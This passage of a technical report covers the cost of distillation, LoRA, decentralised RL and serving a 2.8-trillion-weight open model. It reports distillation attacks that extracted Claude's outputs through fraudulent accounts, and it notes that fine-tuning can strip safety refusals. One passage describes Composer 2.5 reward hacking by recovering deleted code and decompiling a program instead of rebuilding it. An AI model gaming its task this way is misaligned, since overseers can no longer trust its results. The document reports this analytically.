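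RL can only strengthen reasoning that the model already produces sometimes. If a model never solves a problem, all its attempts get the same score and it learns nothing from them. A teacher's examples show the student complete solutions that it might never have found. R1 could find them because it started from a much stronger model. When DeepSeek tried RL on two small models, with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully, and they began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer.

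Distillation still requires someone to train the teacher first, so the gap does not show that it can replace RL. Guo and colleagues report that training R1 took 147,000 H800-hours, on top of the 2.8 million for DeepSeek-V3. They conclude that progress beyond existing models may still need stronger base models and more RL. They also report only one RL run of this size on the 32-billion-weight model, and RL methods have improved since. INTELLECT-2, for example, is a later model of the same size that was trained with RL on scattered GPUs.

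### How much memory fine-tuning takes

Computation was cheap for all six students, but memory is harder to save. Two bytes for every number is close to the minimum for training. A common arrangement uses 16 bytes per weight:

- 2 bytes for the weight itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight, because many updates are too small to change a 16-bit number
- 8 bytes for the optimizer's two running averages

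A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs 1.12 TB. That would fill 14 H100s before the model processed any text, so in practice the job takes at least two eight-GPU servers.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids most of this. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices, A and B, next to each grid of weights W:

W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

Here r is the rank, which sets how thin the matrices are, and α is a fixed scale. A grid of 8,192 × 8,192 has 67 million weights. At rank 16, A is 16 × 8,192 and B is 8,192 × 16, so together they have 262,000 weights, or 0.4% as many. Only the weights in A and B need gradients and running averages.

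LoRA adds about 207 million weights when applied to every layer of Llama 3 70B at rank 16. At 16 bytes each, they take 3.3 GB. The original weights don't change during fine-tuning, so the developer can store them at four bits each, in 35 GB. That leaves about 42 GB of an 80 GB GPU for everything else, mainly the intermediate results.

Whether that is enough depends on the length of the text. If the software keeps only the input to each layer and recalculates the rest, it stores 1.3 MB per token. An average-length example from DeepSeek's set would take 7 GB. An example of the maximum length DeepSeek allowed, 32,768 tokens, would take 43 GB, which is slightly too much unless the software moved some of the data to the server's ordinary memory.

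The next table gives the minimum number of H100s for four model sizes. The counts leave out memory for intermediate results and, for LoRA, the small added matrices.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | H100s | LoRA over 4-bit weights | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 128 GB | 2 | 4 GB | 1 |
| 32 billion | 512 GB | 7 | 16 GB | 1 |
| 70 billion | 1.1 TB | 14 | 35 GB | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 10.7 TB | 135 | 336 GB | 5 |

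### When LoRA is good enough

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in *LoRA Without Regret*. It tested Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at LoRA ranks from 1 to 512, searching for the best learning rate in each case. On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA with a high enough rank learned as fast as full fine-tuning and reached the same prediction error. LoRA also needs only about two-thirds of the operations, because it does not compute gradients for the original weights.

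How well fine-tuning works depends partly on where the added matrices go. Many developers had added them only to attention, but in a test on Llama 3.1 8B, 250 million added weights in attention did worse than 240 million in the feed-forward blocks, which hold most of a model's weights.

The matrices must also be large enough to store what the examples teach. Thinking Machines cites research showing that a model can store about 2 bits per weight, and estimates that training text contains about 1 bit of new information per token. By this count, DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens contain up to 4.3 billion bits, while 207 million added weights can store about 0.4 billion. This overstates the problem, since a student does not have to memorise its examples, but rank 16 might still have been too low for DeepSeek's job. When LoRA reaches its capacity, learning slows but does not stop. In some tests, large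 batches also hurt LoRA's results more than those of full fine-tuning.

RL needs far less capacity, because each answer's score carries only about one bit of information. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B attempted about 10,000 problems 32 times each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. Even rank-1 LoRA, which adds 3 million weights to that model, matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines predicts that LoRA could also reproduce the training of R1-Zero, the version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by RL alone.

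Other tests show broadly similar limits. Baseten (2025), which sells AI computing services, fine-tuned models to write up medical consultations. LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples with ranks 1 and 4, but not with rank 8 or above. Fireworks AI's *three tests to run before you switch from LoRa to FullFT* cites a 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues in which LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics but preserved more of the original model's abilities.

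Fireworks AI also notes that a model can reach almost zero error in training and still fail a task in which one wrong decision ruins the answer. Thinking Machines judged its main supervised tests by prediction error rather than completed tasks, so those tests could miss such failures. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods change a model's weights in very different ways, so two models with equal scores on their training task may behave differently on other tasks.

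### What cheaper GPUs would change

Suppose a small company wants to fine-tune a 70-billion-weight model on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each. With LoRA, this takes one H100 two or three hours and costs less than $10. At the break-even rent of $0.76 an hour, the company would save about $7. Distilling R1 into the 32-billion-weight model would cost $1,300 instead of $5,100, but the $3,800 saved is probably less than a month's pay for the engineer who runs the job. The company would still have to choose the examples and test the result.

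So fine-tuning spreads capability cheaply, but it already did so before any glut. The low price also leaves out the two most expensive ingredients, a strong base model and a strong teacher model, which other companies paid for. If developers stopped releasing good open-weight models, a new actor would have to pretrain its own, at a cost of millions of dollars.

Lower rents would matter more for generating examples in bulk. DeepSeek used 5,000 GPU-hours to create its fine-tuning data, which would cost about $15,000 at late-November rents. At the same number of tokens per GPU-hour, generating 80 billion tokens would take 93,000 GPU-hours and cost $274,000, or $71,000 at $0.76 per GPU-hour. Like the synthetic text for Trinity Large, these examples could come from scattered GPUs.

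A glut would also help with full fine-tuning of the largest open models. Fine-tuning a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way requires at least 17 eight-GPU servers on a fast network, and a failed neocloud might put a cluster like that on the market.

### Access to a teacher

The strongest teachers are closed models, which customers can use only through services run by the developer or its partners. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee that month.

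The accusations had grown by September, when a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named those three companies and also Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and say it has considerably shortened development and cut training costs. Anthropic had by then raised its own count to seven Chinese companies, and ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that one campaign, by Alibaba, involved 151 million exchanges.

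These reports are better evidence that distillation took place than of how much it contributed. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that they do not measure its role in China's AI industry as a whole. The American developers compete with the companies they accuse. DeepSeek's own account is narrower than the agencies'. Guo and colleagues write that DeepSeek did not deliberately add synthetic text to DeepSeek-V3's pretraining data, though some of the web pages it collected contained answers from OpenAI's models. This covers only pretraining, so it doesn't settle what DeepSeek used for fine-tuning.

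A test by Anthropic gives a better idea of how much a strong teacher helps. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that a model distilled on the complete reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. With only summaries of that reasoning, the score was 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning therefore lowered the student's score by almost nine points, but the student still scored well above the 49.2% that R1 achieved in January 2025.

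Anthropic now restricts access to the full reasoning, blocks requests that try to extract it and closes the accounts of repeat offenders. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence of a fall of about 90–99% in the amount of data that distillers collect. Distillers are paying customers, so according to 许, Anthropic gave up significant revenue on trillions of tokens, and it warned that distillers could move to models with weaker protection.

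Fine-tuning a model on another model's outputs takes few chips. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens, they would contain 80 billion tokens. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on all of them once would take about 12,500 H100-hours, or two days on 256 GPUs, and cost about $37,000. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took more than 200 times as many GPU-hours. Anthropic argues that distillers need many chips of their own, and that export controls on chips therefore limit distillation too. The controls could still slow these companies down, but mainly by limiting pretraining and RL.

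A new actor can also use an open-weight teacher, which is simpler. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that lets anyone use it. Whoever runs such a model can record all of its reasoning, and no developer can close their account. Restrictions on closed models therefore protect only the lead those models have over open ones, and cheap GPUs would make open teachers cheaper to run.

### Knowledge that the developer left out

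Guo and colleagues acknowledge that further fine-tuning could weaken the safety protections of a public model. A model usually learns dangerous material first, and developers teach it to refuse dangerous requests late in training. Fine-tuning can undo the refusals without removing that knowledge.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested a stronger protection, in which the developer filters dangerous material out of the text before pretraining. The experiments removed material relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models resisted later attempts to teach them that material much better than models that had only received safety training after pretraining, and the filtering did not noticeably reduce their other abilities.

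This fits what happened with R1. The students could learn to reason from relatively few examples because they already knew a good deal of mathematics and programming. A model that lacks the basic facts of a subject has to learn them from the fine-tuning text, which takes considerably more training. Cheaper GPUs help with that training but not with obtaining the text. Filtering is not complete protection, though, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. A model connected to a search engine might therefore not need to have learned it. The filtered models were also small, and the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

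A teacher model can also supply material missing from the student's training data. Anthropic says Zhipu (also called Z.AI) distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models, and warns that companies have released distilled models without safeguards to match their abilities.

In October 2026 Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes it as an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-weight class. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before releasing the weights. The company says this made the model less capable of cyberattacks.

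Filtering may work less well against hacking than against biological weapons, because hacking overlaps with ordinary programming. A developer can remove texts about attacks, but a model that gets better at finding and fixing software faults also gets better at exploiting them. Specialised biology is probably easier to separate from the rest of what a model needs to learn.

The timing of the filtering may also matter. Maier (2026) infers in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model has the same base as its predecessor, Kimi K3, and differs mainly in the training that followed. If so, Moonshot filtered only the later training data, and the base model had already learned whatever its pretraining text contained about cyberattacks. The results in *Deep Ignorance* would then be weak evidence of how well the protection will hold.

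Fine-tuning all 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 would need about 45 TB of GPU memory, or 560 H100s. LoRA on 4-bit weights would need only a few servers, so the model's size does little to prevent fine-tuning, even at today's GPU rental prices.

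## INTELLECT-2: reinforcement learning on scattered GPUs

RL needs only problems and a way to score the answers, whereas distillation needs a stronger model to copy. Much of RL's computation can run on scattered GPUs. Prime Intellect tested this in spring 2025 with INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. More than 800 machines, many offered by outside contributors, helped train it. Epoch AI called this the largest decentralised RL run up to December 2025.

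### Why the work divides

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe a loop with a central trainer and many workers:

1. The trainer, a trusted cluster, publishes a new version of the weights.
2. Each worker downloads it and writes 16 answers to each problem it receives.
3. A program gives every correct answer a score of 1 and every other answer 0.
4. Validators check that the workers ran the right model.
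5. The trainer collects 4,096 answers to 256 problems and adjusts the weights.

The workers never exchange data with one another. They also need less memory than the trainer, because they store no gradients or optimizer averages. They send back little data. If an answer averages 5,000 tokens, at about four bytes per token, the whole batch is roughly 80 MB of text. A home connection could upload that in about 11 seconds at 60 megabits per second (Mbps), which Epoch AI gives as a typical speed.

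The trainer uses GRPO, which compares each answer's score with the average for the same problem. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so correct answers count as +0.75 and wrong ones as −0.25. Some versions also rescale these values. Training then makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. When all 16 scores were the same, every value was zero, so Prime Intellect discarded the group and had the workers generate more answers until the batch was full. This moved even more of the work to the scattered machines.

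Jaghouar and colleagues put the workers' computation at 4 to 4.5 times the trainer's, which is higher than the usual rules predict. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes 2N operations and training on it takes 6N, so the workers would have had to generate 12 to 14 tokens for every one the trainer used. Discarded answers explain some of this. The figure may also include arithmetic capacity left idle while a GPU generates text.

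### Hiding the download

The weights are the only large file in the training loop. At two bytes each, 32 billion weights take up 64 GB, and every worker needs a new copy after every training step. Sending one copy takes 85 minutes at 100 Mbps and 8.5 minutes at 1 gigabit per second (Gbps). Prime Intellect sent the file in pieces through relay servers, so workers could start downloading before the relays had all of it. Delivery took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 Mbps.

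In the main run, a full batch of checked answers was ready about 29 minutes after the new weights arrived, or 43 minutes after the trainer sent them. The trainer took 21 minutes to process a batch. If it had waited each time for answers from the newest version of the model, it would have been idle two-thirds of the time.

Asynchronous RL avoids the wait by training on answers from a slightly older version of the model. The workers keep generating answers while the trainer computes and the next weights are being sent. Since 43 minutes is about as long as two training steps, a delay of two steps was enough, and Jaghouar and colleagues report that the trainer was hardly ever idle.

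In Prime Intellect's test with a 1.5-billion-weight model, training went as well with delays of up to four steps as with none. A worker on a 1 Gbps line would stay well within that range. On a 100 Mbps line, a new version of the model would be four steps old on arrival, and the worker would use it for another four steps while downloading the next. Prime Intellect didn't test delays that long, so a worker on such a slow line would be of doubtful use unless the download were smaller.

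Training can also become unstable. The trainer used each batch for eight updates, so by the last one the model was no longer the same as at the start of the batch. GRPO keeps track of this with a ratio ρ for each token, the token's probability now divided by its probability at the start. With A for the answer's value, such as +0.75, the usual objective for each token is

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

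where clip keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. This limits the reward for good answers but not the penalty for bad ones. If A is −0.25 and ρ reaches 100, the result is −25, and one token can wreck the update. Prime Intellect capped ρ at 4 in such cases, which limits the result to −1. Training became much more stable, although its larger test models still tended to collapse eventually.

### Checking strangers' work

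Anyone with suitable hardware could join, so some workers might have cheated to save computation. Under Prime Intellect's main defence, TOPLOC, each worker records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal numbers every 32 tokens. A validator then runs the finished text through the correct model and compares the fingerprints to check whether the worker used a different or more heavily quantized model. The validator can process many tokens at once, while the worker has to generate them one at a time, so checking takes as little as a hundredth of the time the worker needed. Recording the fingerprints slows the worker down by only about 1%.

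A worker could also cheat by stopping its answers early, so the validator checks that the model was reasonably likely to stop there. A formula based on the worker's address and the step number chooses its problems, so the worker can't pick easy ones. Validators check only a random sample of the work, but a worker that fails a check loses its place and pays a penalty.

Someone who rents small lots from ordinary cloud companies would control the software and could skip most of this.

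### Small gains over a strong base

INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba had trained extensively with RL. Prime Intellect gave it 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 programming tasks, and ran its experiments over two weeks. IFEval, in the last row, tests how well a model follows instructions.

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 76.6% | 78.8% | +2.2 |
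| AIME 2025 | 64.8% | 64.9% | +0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 66.1% | 67.8% | +1.7 |
| GPQA | 66.3% | 66.8% | +0.5 |
| IFEval | 83.4% | 81.5% | −1.9 |

The largest gain is less than one problem on a 30-problem competition. The model improved considerably on its training problems, so the scattered system could train a model, but the training added little to the model's general ability. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute this to the earlier RL, which had left little room for improvement, and suggest that better base models or better tasks would help. The fall on IFEval probably came from practising only mathematics and programming. The model also failed to learn to think for a requested number of tokens, although Prime Intellect rewarded this too.

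### Sending only the weights that changed

Work from 2026 has made the 64 GB download largely unnecessary. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that, in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, about 99% of the 16-bit weights stay exactly the same from one RL step to the next.

The reason is rounding. The trainer keeps a precise copy of each weight, but the model runs on 16-bit copies, which can't represent a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.01, that is about 0.00004. A typical RL step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so the 16-bit copy changes only after around 13 steps in the same direction. Larger steps would change more weights, but they made training unstable.

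The trainer can therefore send only the new values and their positions. The workers end up with exactly the same 16-bit weights as they would from a full download. The compressed updates used to pretrain Covenant-72B, by contrast, leave some information for later rounds. For a 7-billion-weight model, the file shrank from 14 GB to 140 MB. With an update every 50 seconds, the bandwidth needed to keep the GPUs busy 90% of the time fell from 20 Gbps to 0.2 Gbps.

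Updates to larger models are also small relative to the full file. In an example from Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL is cheaper than you think*, the full file is 1,024 gibibytes (1.1 TB) and the average update is 2% of that. *Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter* (Jiang, 2026) describes files of about 500 GB in which fewer than 1% of the weights may change. The table applies Miahi and Belilovsky's hundredfold saving to a model the size of INTELLECT-2 and uses Fireworks AI's sizes for the larger model.

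| What the trainer sends | Size | At 100 Mbps | At 1 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion weights, all | 64 GB | 85 minutes | 8.5 minutes |
| 32 billion weights, changes only | 0.64 GB | 51 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Fireworks AI's example, all | 1.1 TB | 24 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Fireworks AI's example, changes only | 22 GB | 29 minutes | 3 minutes |

*RL over Commodity Networks* (2026), which also proposes sending only the changes to the weights, puts typical links between cloud regions or providers at 1–10 Gbps. At those speeds, weight updates are no longer a serious obstacle, even for very large models. Baseten's *Optimizing delta weight syncs for managed rollouts* reports updating separate clusters around the world in under 40 seconds. Baseten and Fireworks AI have a commercial interest because they both sell this service, but their figures are consistent with the arithmetic.

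Small updates also let much weaker machines take part. Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes 14 Macs in four countries that generated answers for a model with 8.3 billion weights, while a single B200 did the training. The model learned to answer biomedical questions by searching research papers, and its score on new questions rose from 29% to 63%. That gain is far larger than any of INTELLECT-2's, though it is for one narrow skill in a small model.

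The trainer could also be split. Miahi and Belilovsky combined DiLoCo with the same rounding rule, so that several trainers exchanged only changes large enough to affect the next calculation. In their tests on mathematics problems, this worked as well as ordinary DiLoCo and cut the data sent between trainers more than 17-fold in the largest test.

### INTELLECT-3: back to one cluster

Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, on a single cluster instead of scattered GPUs. The model, from late 2025, is a mixture-of-experts with 106 billion weights, of which it uses 12 billion per token. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) report in *INTELLECT-3* that fine-tuning, RL and trial runs took two months on 512 H200s connected by InfiniBand. If the cluster was busy throughout, that is about 740,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $5.1 million at the late-November rent of $6.88 per GPU-hour.

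The model started from Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air base and scored higher than Z.ai's own finished version on every test reported. It reached 90.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 84.6%, and 69.3% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 61.5%. RL accounts for only part of the gain, because Prime Intellect first fine-tuned the model on a large set of examples, many of them written by a version of R1. Scores were still rising when the RL run ended.

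Senghaas and colleagues don't say why they used one cluster, but their report suggests several reasons. Fine-tuning came first and used all 512 GPUs as one machine. Sending the 212 GB of weights at INTELLECT-2's delivery speed would have taken 48 minutes, nearly as long as two training steps, and Miahi and Belilovsky had not yet published their method. The new model also trained on tasks that required running code and using tools, sometimes for up to 200 turns, so thousands of isolated test environments had to respond quickly. And a company that can get 512 GPUs in one place doesn't have to check strangers' work.

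Most of the RL work could still have run elsewhere. Of the 60 eight-GPU servers used for it, 16 trained the model and 44 generated answers. Those 44 worked independently, so only the 128 GPUs that trained the model needed fast links between servers. Adding more servers to generate answers raised the output in proportion.

That split matters if small lots become much cheaper than clusters. If H100s cost $2.95 an hour for the trainer and the break-even rent of $0.76 for the workers, the average would be $1.34, which is 54% less than renting everything in the cluster. Pretraining on 128 scattered lots would need a discount of about 64% to match the cost of a cluster, because the extra replicas waste computation. RL has no such penalty as long as the answers are recent enough.

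### Composer 2: a trillion weights across several sites

The largest distributed RL run described in 2026, by model size, appears to be the one for Composer 2, Cursor's coding model. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open-weight model with 1.04 trillion weights, trained it further on code and then applied RL. The RL run used GPUs in three regions, and clusters in the United States and Europe generated the answers. After every step, the trainer uploaded a few gigabytes of weight changes to ordinary cloud storage, and each cluster downloaded them. Some clusters and test environments failed during the run, but training continued.

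Small rounding differences between machines can make a mixture-of-experts model route the same token to different experts during inference and training, which distorts the update. Cursor's inference workers therefore recorded which experts they had used, and the trainer reused those choices. A buyer who combined several generations of GPUs would probably need to do the same.

Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's own test of programming tasks, while Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0%. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, Composer 2 scored 61.7%. Kimi K2.5 scored 47.3% on that test when Cursor ran it and 50.8% when Moonshot did. On a third test, which involves fixing software in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored only slightly higher than the result Moonshot reported for Kimi K2.5. These gains include the effect of the extra training on code, and Cursor's test resembles the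 tasks the model practised.

The report also shows that Composer 2's average score and its best score over several attempts at each task both rose during RL training. The rise in its best score suggests that RL taught the model to solve some problems it had rarely or never solved before, rather than only making it more consistent.

All of this ran on professionally managed clusters, so it is good evidence for a buyer of a few mid-sized lots but weaker evidence for one buying hundreds of unreliable lots.

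### RL's share of training computation

A current figure for the leading labs is hard to find. Anthropic's record of pretraining loss does not help because, as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not depend on RL. The best available figure is for Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, from May 2026. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that 85% of the model's total computation went into Cursor's own post-training and RL. If the rest was used by Moonshot, which developed the base model, Cursor used more than five times as much computation as Moonshot. However, the 85% may include further pretraining on code, and a specialised coding model is a poor guide to general ones.

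For comparison, turning DeepSeek-V3 into R1 took about 5% of the two models' combined GPU-hours. RL has grown since then. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* argues that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of progress therefore came from post-training and RL alone.

RL's share of training also depends on whether it is measured in operations or GPU-hours. Epoch AI assumes that GPUs reach 5–20% of their rated speed in RL and 15–35% in pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, if half of a model's training operations were RL, RL would take two-thirds of the GPU-hours. As RL's share grows, more of the work could move to scattered GPUs, though how much more is uncertain.

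### Base models, tasks and scoring

Cheap GPUs would not give a new actor a strong base model. INTELLECT-2, INTELLECT-3 and Composer 2 all started from models that Chinese companies had pretrained and released. The quality of the base model affects how well it performs after RL. When Cursor gave a smaller model different amounts of extra training on code, the versions that predicted code better also scored higher after the same RL.

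Good tasks are scarce too. When Prime Intellect trained a 7-billion-weight model on an unfiltered set of mathematics problems, the model's scores barely improved. They rose much more when the set contained only problems that the model solved in one to four of eight attempts. As a model improves, the developer has to find harder problems. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2, according to *Introducing Composer 2.5*. In one type of task, an AI agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model must rebuild it so that the original tests pass.

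The tasks also need environments to run in. Training INTELLECT-3 on programming problems used more than 4,000 isolated environments at a time, and Cursor's system can manage hundreds of thousands in each cluster. The environments run mainly on CPUs, which a buyer of GPUs would have to rent separately.

Scoring is perhaps the hardest part to get right, because RL reinforces whatever earns points. INTELLECT-3's automatic checker rejected enough correct mathematics answers that Prime Intellect had a second model review every rejection. Accepting work that should fail is more dangerous. Composer 2.5 sometimes recovered deleted code from leftover files instead of writing it again, and once it decompiled a program to reconstruct the missing part. Cursor caught these cases with monitoring tools, whereas more GPUs would have let the model practise the shortcut faster.

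*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of coding agents, so RL on someone else's base model can produce a strong coding agent. Cursor still announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much computation, at Colossus 2, a single site with the equivalent of a million H100s.

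## Kimi K3.1 Pro: running a very large open model on older GPUs

Cursor and Prime Intellect trained other companies' open models further, but many owners of cheap GPUs would just want to run one. In early December 2026 the strongest open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which had published the weights a month earlier. It has 2.8 trillion weights, too many to fit on one server with eight A100s, H100s, H200s or B200s. Four H100 servers can run it together, but matching the cost per token of a large, modern system is much harder.

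### How far behind the closed models it is

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on the Progress Index, which is run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had matched that score 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights and 93 days before 3 December, when Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

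Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, a post that compared models on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

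Kimi K3.1 Pro's results show a similar contrast. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, ahead of GPT-6 Astra (58.2%) and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%). On Agent Arena, which judges models by how real users' sessions go, the model came first among open-weight models but only 13th overall, according to 问舟 (2026), *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

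Anyone who runs the model therefore gets roughly the equivalent of the best public model from three to ten months ago, without the hacking skills that Moonshot tried to filter out. The closed companies also have stronger unreleased models, which these measures leave out.

### What has to fit in memory

Kimi K3.1 Pro is July's Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning. Most published measurements are for K3, but they should carry over because both models have 2.8 trillion weights and use 104 billion per token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a model with 93 layers, nearly all of which contain 896 experts. A router picks 16 of them for each token, and two more experts in each of these layers process every token.

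Moonshot stores most weights in MXFP4, a format that uses 4 bits per weight plus a shared 8-bit scale for every 32 weights. At exactly 4 bits each, the weights would take 1.4 TB. The scales and some parts kept at higher precision bring the K3 download to 1.56 TB.

The table compares this with five types of GPU. The smallest groups come from *Kimi K3*, SGLang's guide to running the model. SGLang is a free program for serving language models. The room left is the memory available for users' data, assuming the software fills 85% of each GPU's memory and keeps the rest as working space. The rents are EconoTimes' late-November figures.

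| GPU | Memory of eight GPUs | Smallest group for K3 | Room left per GPU | Rent for the group, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 640 GB | – | – | – |
| H100 | 640 GB | 32 | 19 GB | $94 |
| H200 | 1,128 GB | 16 | 22 GB | $110 |
| B200 | 1,536 GB | 16 | 66 GB | $152 |
| B300 | 2,304 GB | 8 | 50 GB | $87 |

Eight B200s are only 25 GB short of the memory needed to load the model, before counting the memory for users' requests. SGLang gives no recipe for A100s, although 32 of them have as much memory as 32 H100s.

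Hyperstack, a cloud company that tested K3, needed 32 H100s, although 24 would have had enough memory for the weights. It explains that tensor parallelism has to divide the model's 96 attention heads and its 7,168 numbers per token evenly among the GPUs. 7,168 is not divisible by 24, but both numbers are divisible by 32. Hyperstack's 32 H100s cost $64 an hour at its interruptible rate.

At late-November rents, the newest chips are also the cheapest way to run the model at all. Four H100 servers would cost less per hour than one B300 server only if H100s rented for less than $2.71 per GPU-hour.

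### How many users fit

Long conversations take up little memory in K3 because only 24 of its layers keep a KV cache that grows with every token. The other 69 update a fixed-size summary as they process text, as LMCache's *Kimi K3* explains.

On the page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, a user reported measurements from two servers with eight H200s each. The software set aside 7.95 GB on each GPU for a cache of 308,608 tokens, or about 26 KB per token. A conversation of 128,000 tokens therefore takes 3.3 GB, compared with 43 GB for the much smaller Llama 3 70B. Kimi K3.1 Pro may need even less because its software can store the cache with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, according to the project behind vLLM, another free program for serving models.

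If each of the 96 heads keeps a grid of 128 × 128 numbers at four bytes each, one fixed summary takes about 0.43 GB over 69 layers. SGLang reserves up to five summaries per request, partly so that it can reuse earlier parts of a conversation. They can therefore take up to 2.2 GB per user, even for a very short conversation.

On eight B300s, these summaries limit SGLang to 101 requests at a time. The cache also sets the limit on the two H200 servers. SGLang can divide the cache among GPUs on Blackwell chips, but its setup for older chips puts the same cache on every GPU, so sixteen GPUs hold no more text than one. The 308,608 tokens were enough for 54 short chats in the user's test, but would be enough for only six coding agents with 50,000 tokens each.

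Four H100 servers should hold about as many users as two H200 servers. Each H100 has nearly as much memory left as each H200, and each summary is spread over twice as many GPUs.

### Number formats and memory bandwidth

A GPU can store numbers in a format that it cannot multiply directly. Blackwell chips can multiply both 4-bit and 8-bit numbers directly, and SGLang runs K3 on them with 4-bit weights and 8-bit intermediate results. The H100 and H200 can multiply 8-bit numbers directly, but not numbers in the 4-bit MXFP4 format. The A100 can directly multiply 8-bit whole numbers, but not the 8-bit floating-point numbers that newer models use.

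On an H100 or H200, software called Marlin therefore expands each 4-bit weight to 16 bits just before using it. This still saves memory, but the arithmetic is no faster than with 16-bit weights. An H100 multiplies 16-bit numbers at 990 trillion operations per second, while a B200 multiplies 8-bit numbers at about 4,500 trillion. A100s can also run models with 4-bit weights, according to the community page for *Kimi K2.6 REAM-25%*, a version of an earlier Kimi model. That model uses whole-number weights, though, so somebody would have to adapt K3's weights or the software to run K3 on A100s.

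The slower arithmetic matters mainly when the model processes a prompt. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, by Umans, a company that serves the model, confirms this.

To generate one token for one user, the GPUs must read 104 billion weights, or about 55 GB. Sixteen H200s have a combined memory bandwidth of 76.8 TB per second, so in theory they could generate almost 1,400 tokens per second. In the user's test, they generated 16.8 per second. Some loss is unavoidable, because the GPUs must exchange results in every layer and wait for whichever GPU holds the most of the chosen experts. The user blames the conversion from 4 to 16 bits, but the 80-fold gap suggests that much of the loss comes from software that nobody had yet tuned for these chips.

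Speculative decoding can speed up answers for a single user. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, so it reads some of its weights once for several tokens. SGLang's version predicts seven tokens at a time. The predictions also need memory, which lowers the request limit on eight B300s from 101 to 68. According to SGLang, the speedup is largest for short chats and shrinks as prompts get longer.

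### Why a mixture-of-experts model gains from a larger group

When an ordinary model serves many users at once, the GPUs read each weight once for all of them. A mixture-of-experts model benefits less, because different users' tokens need different experts. If b requests choose their experts independently, the share of a layer's experts that the GPUs must read is

1 − (1 − 16/896)^b

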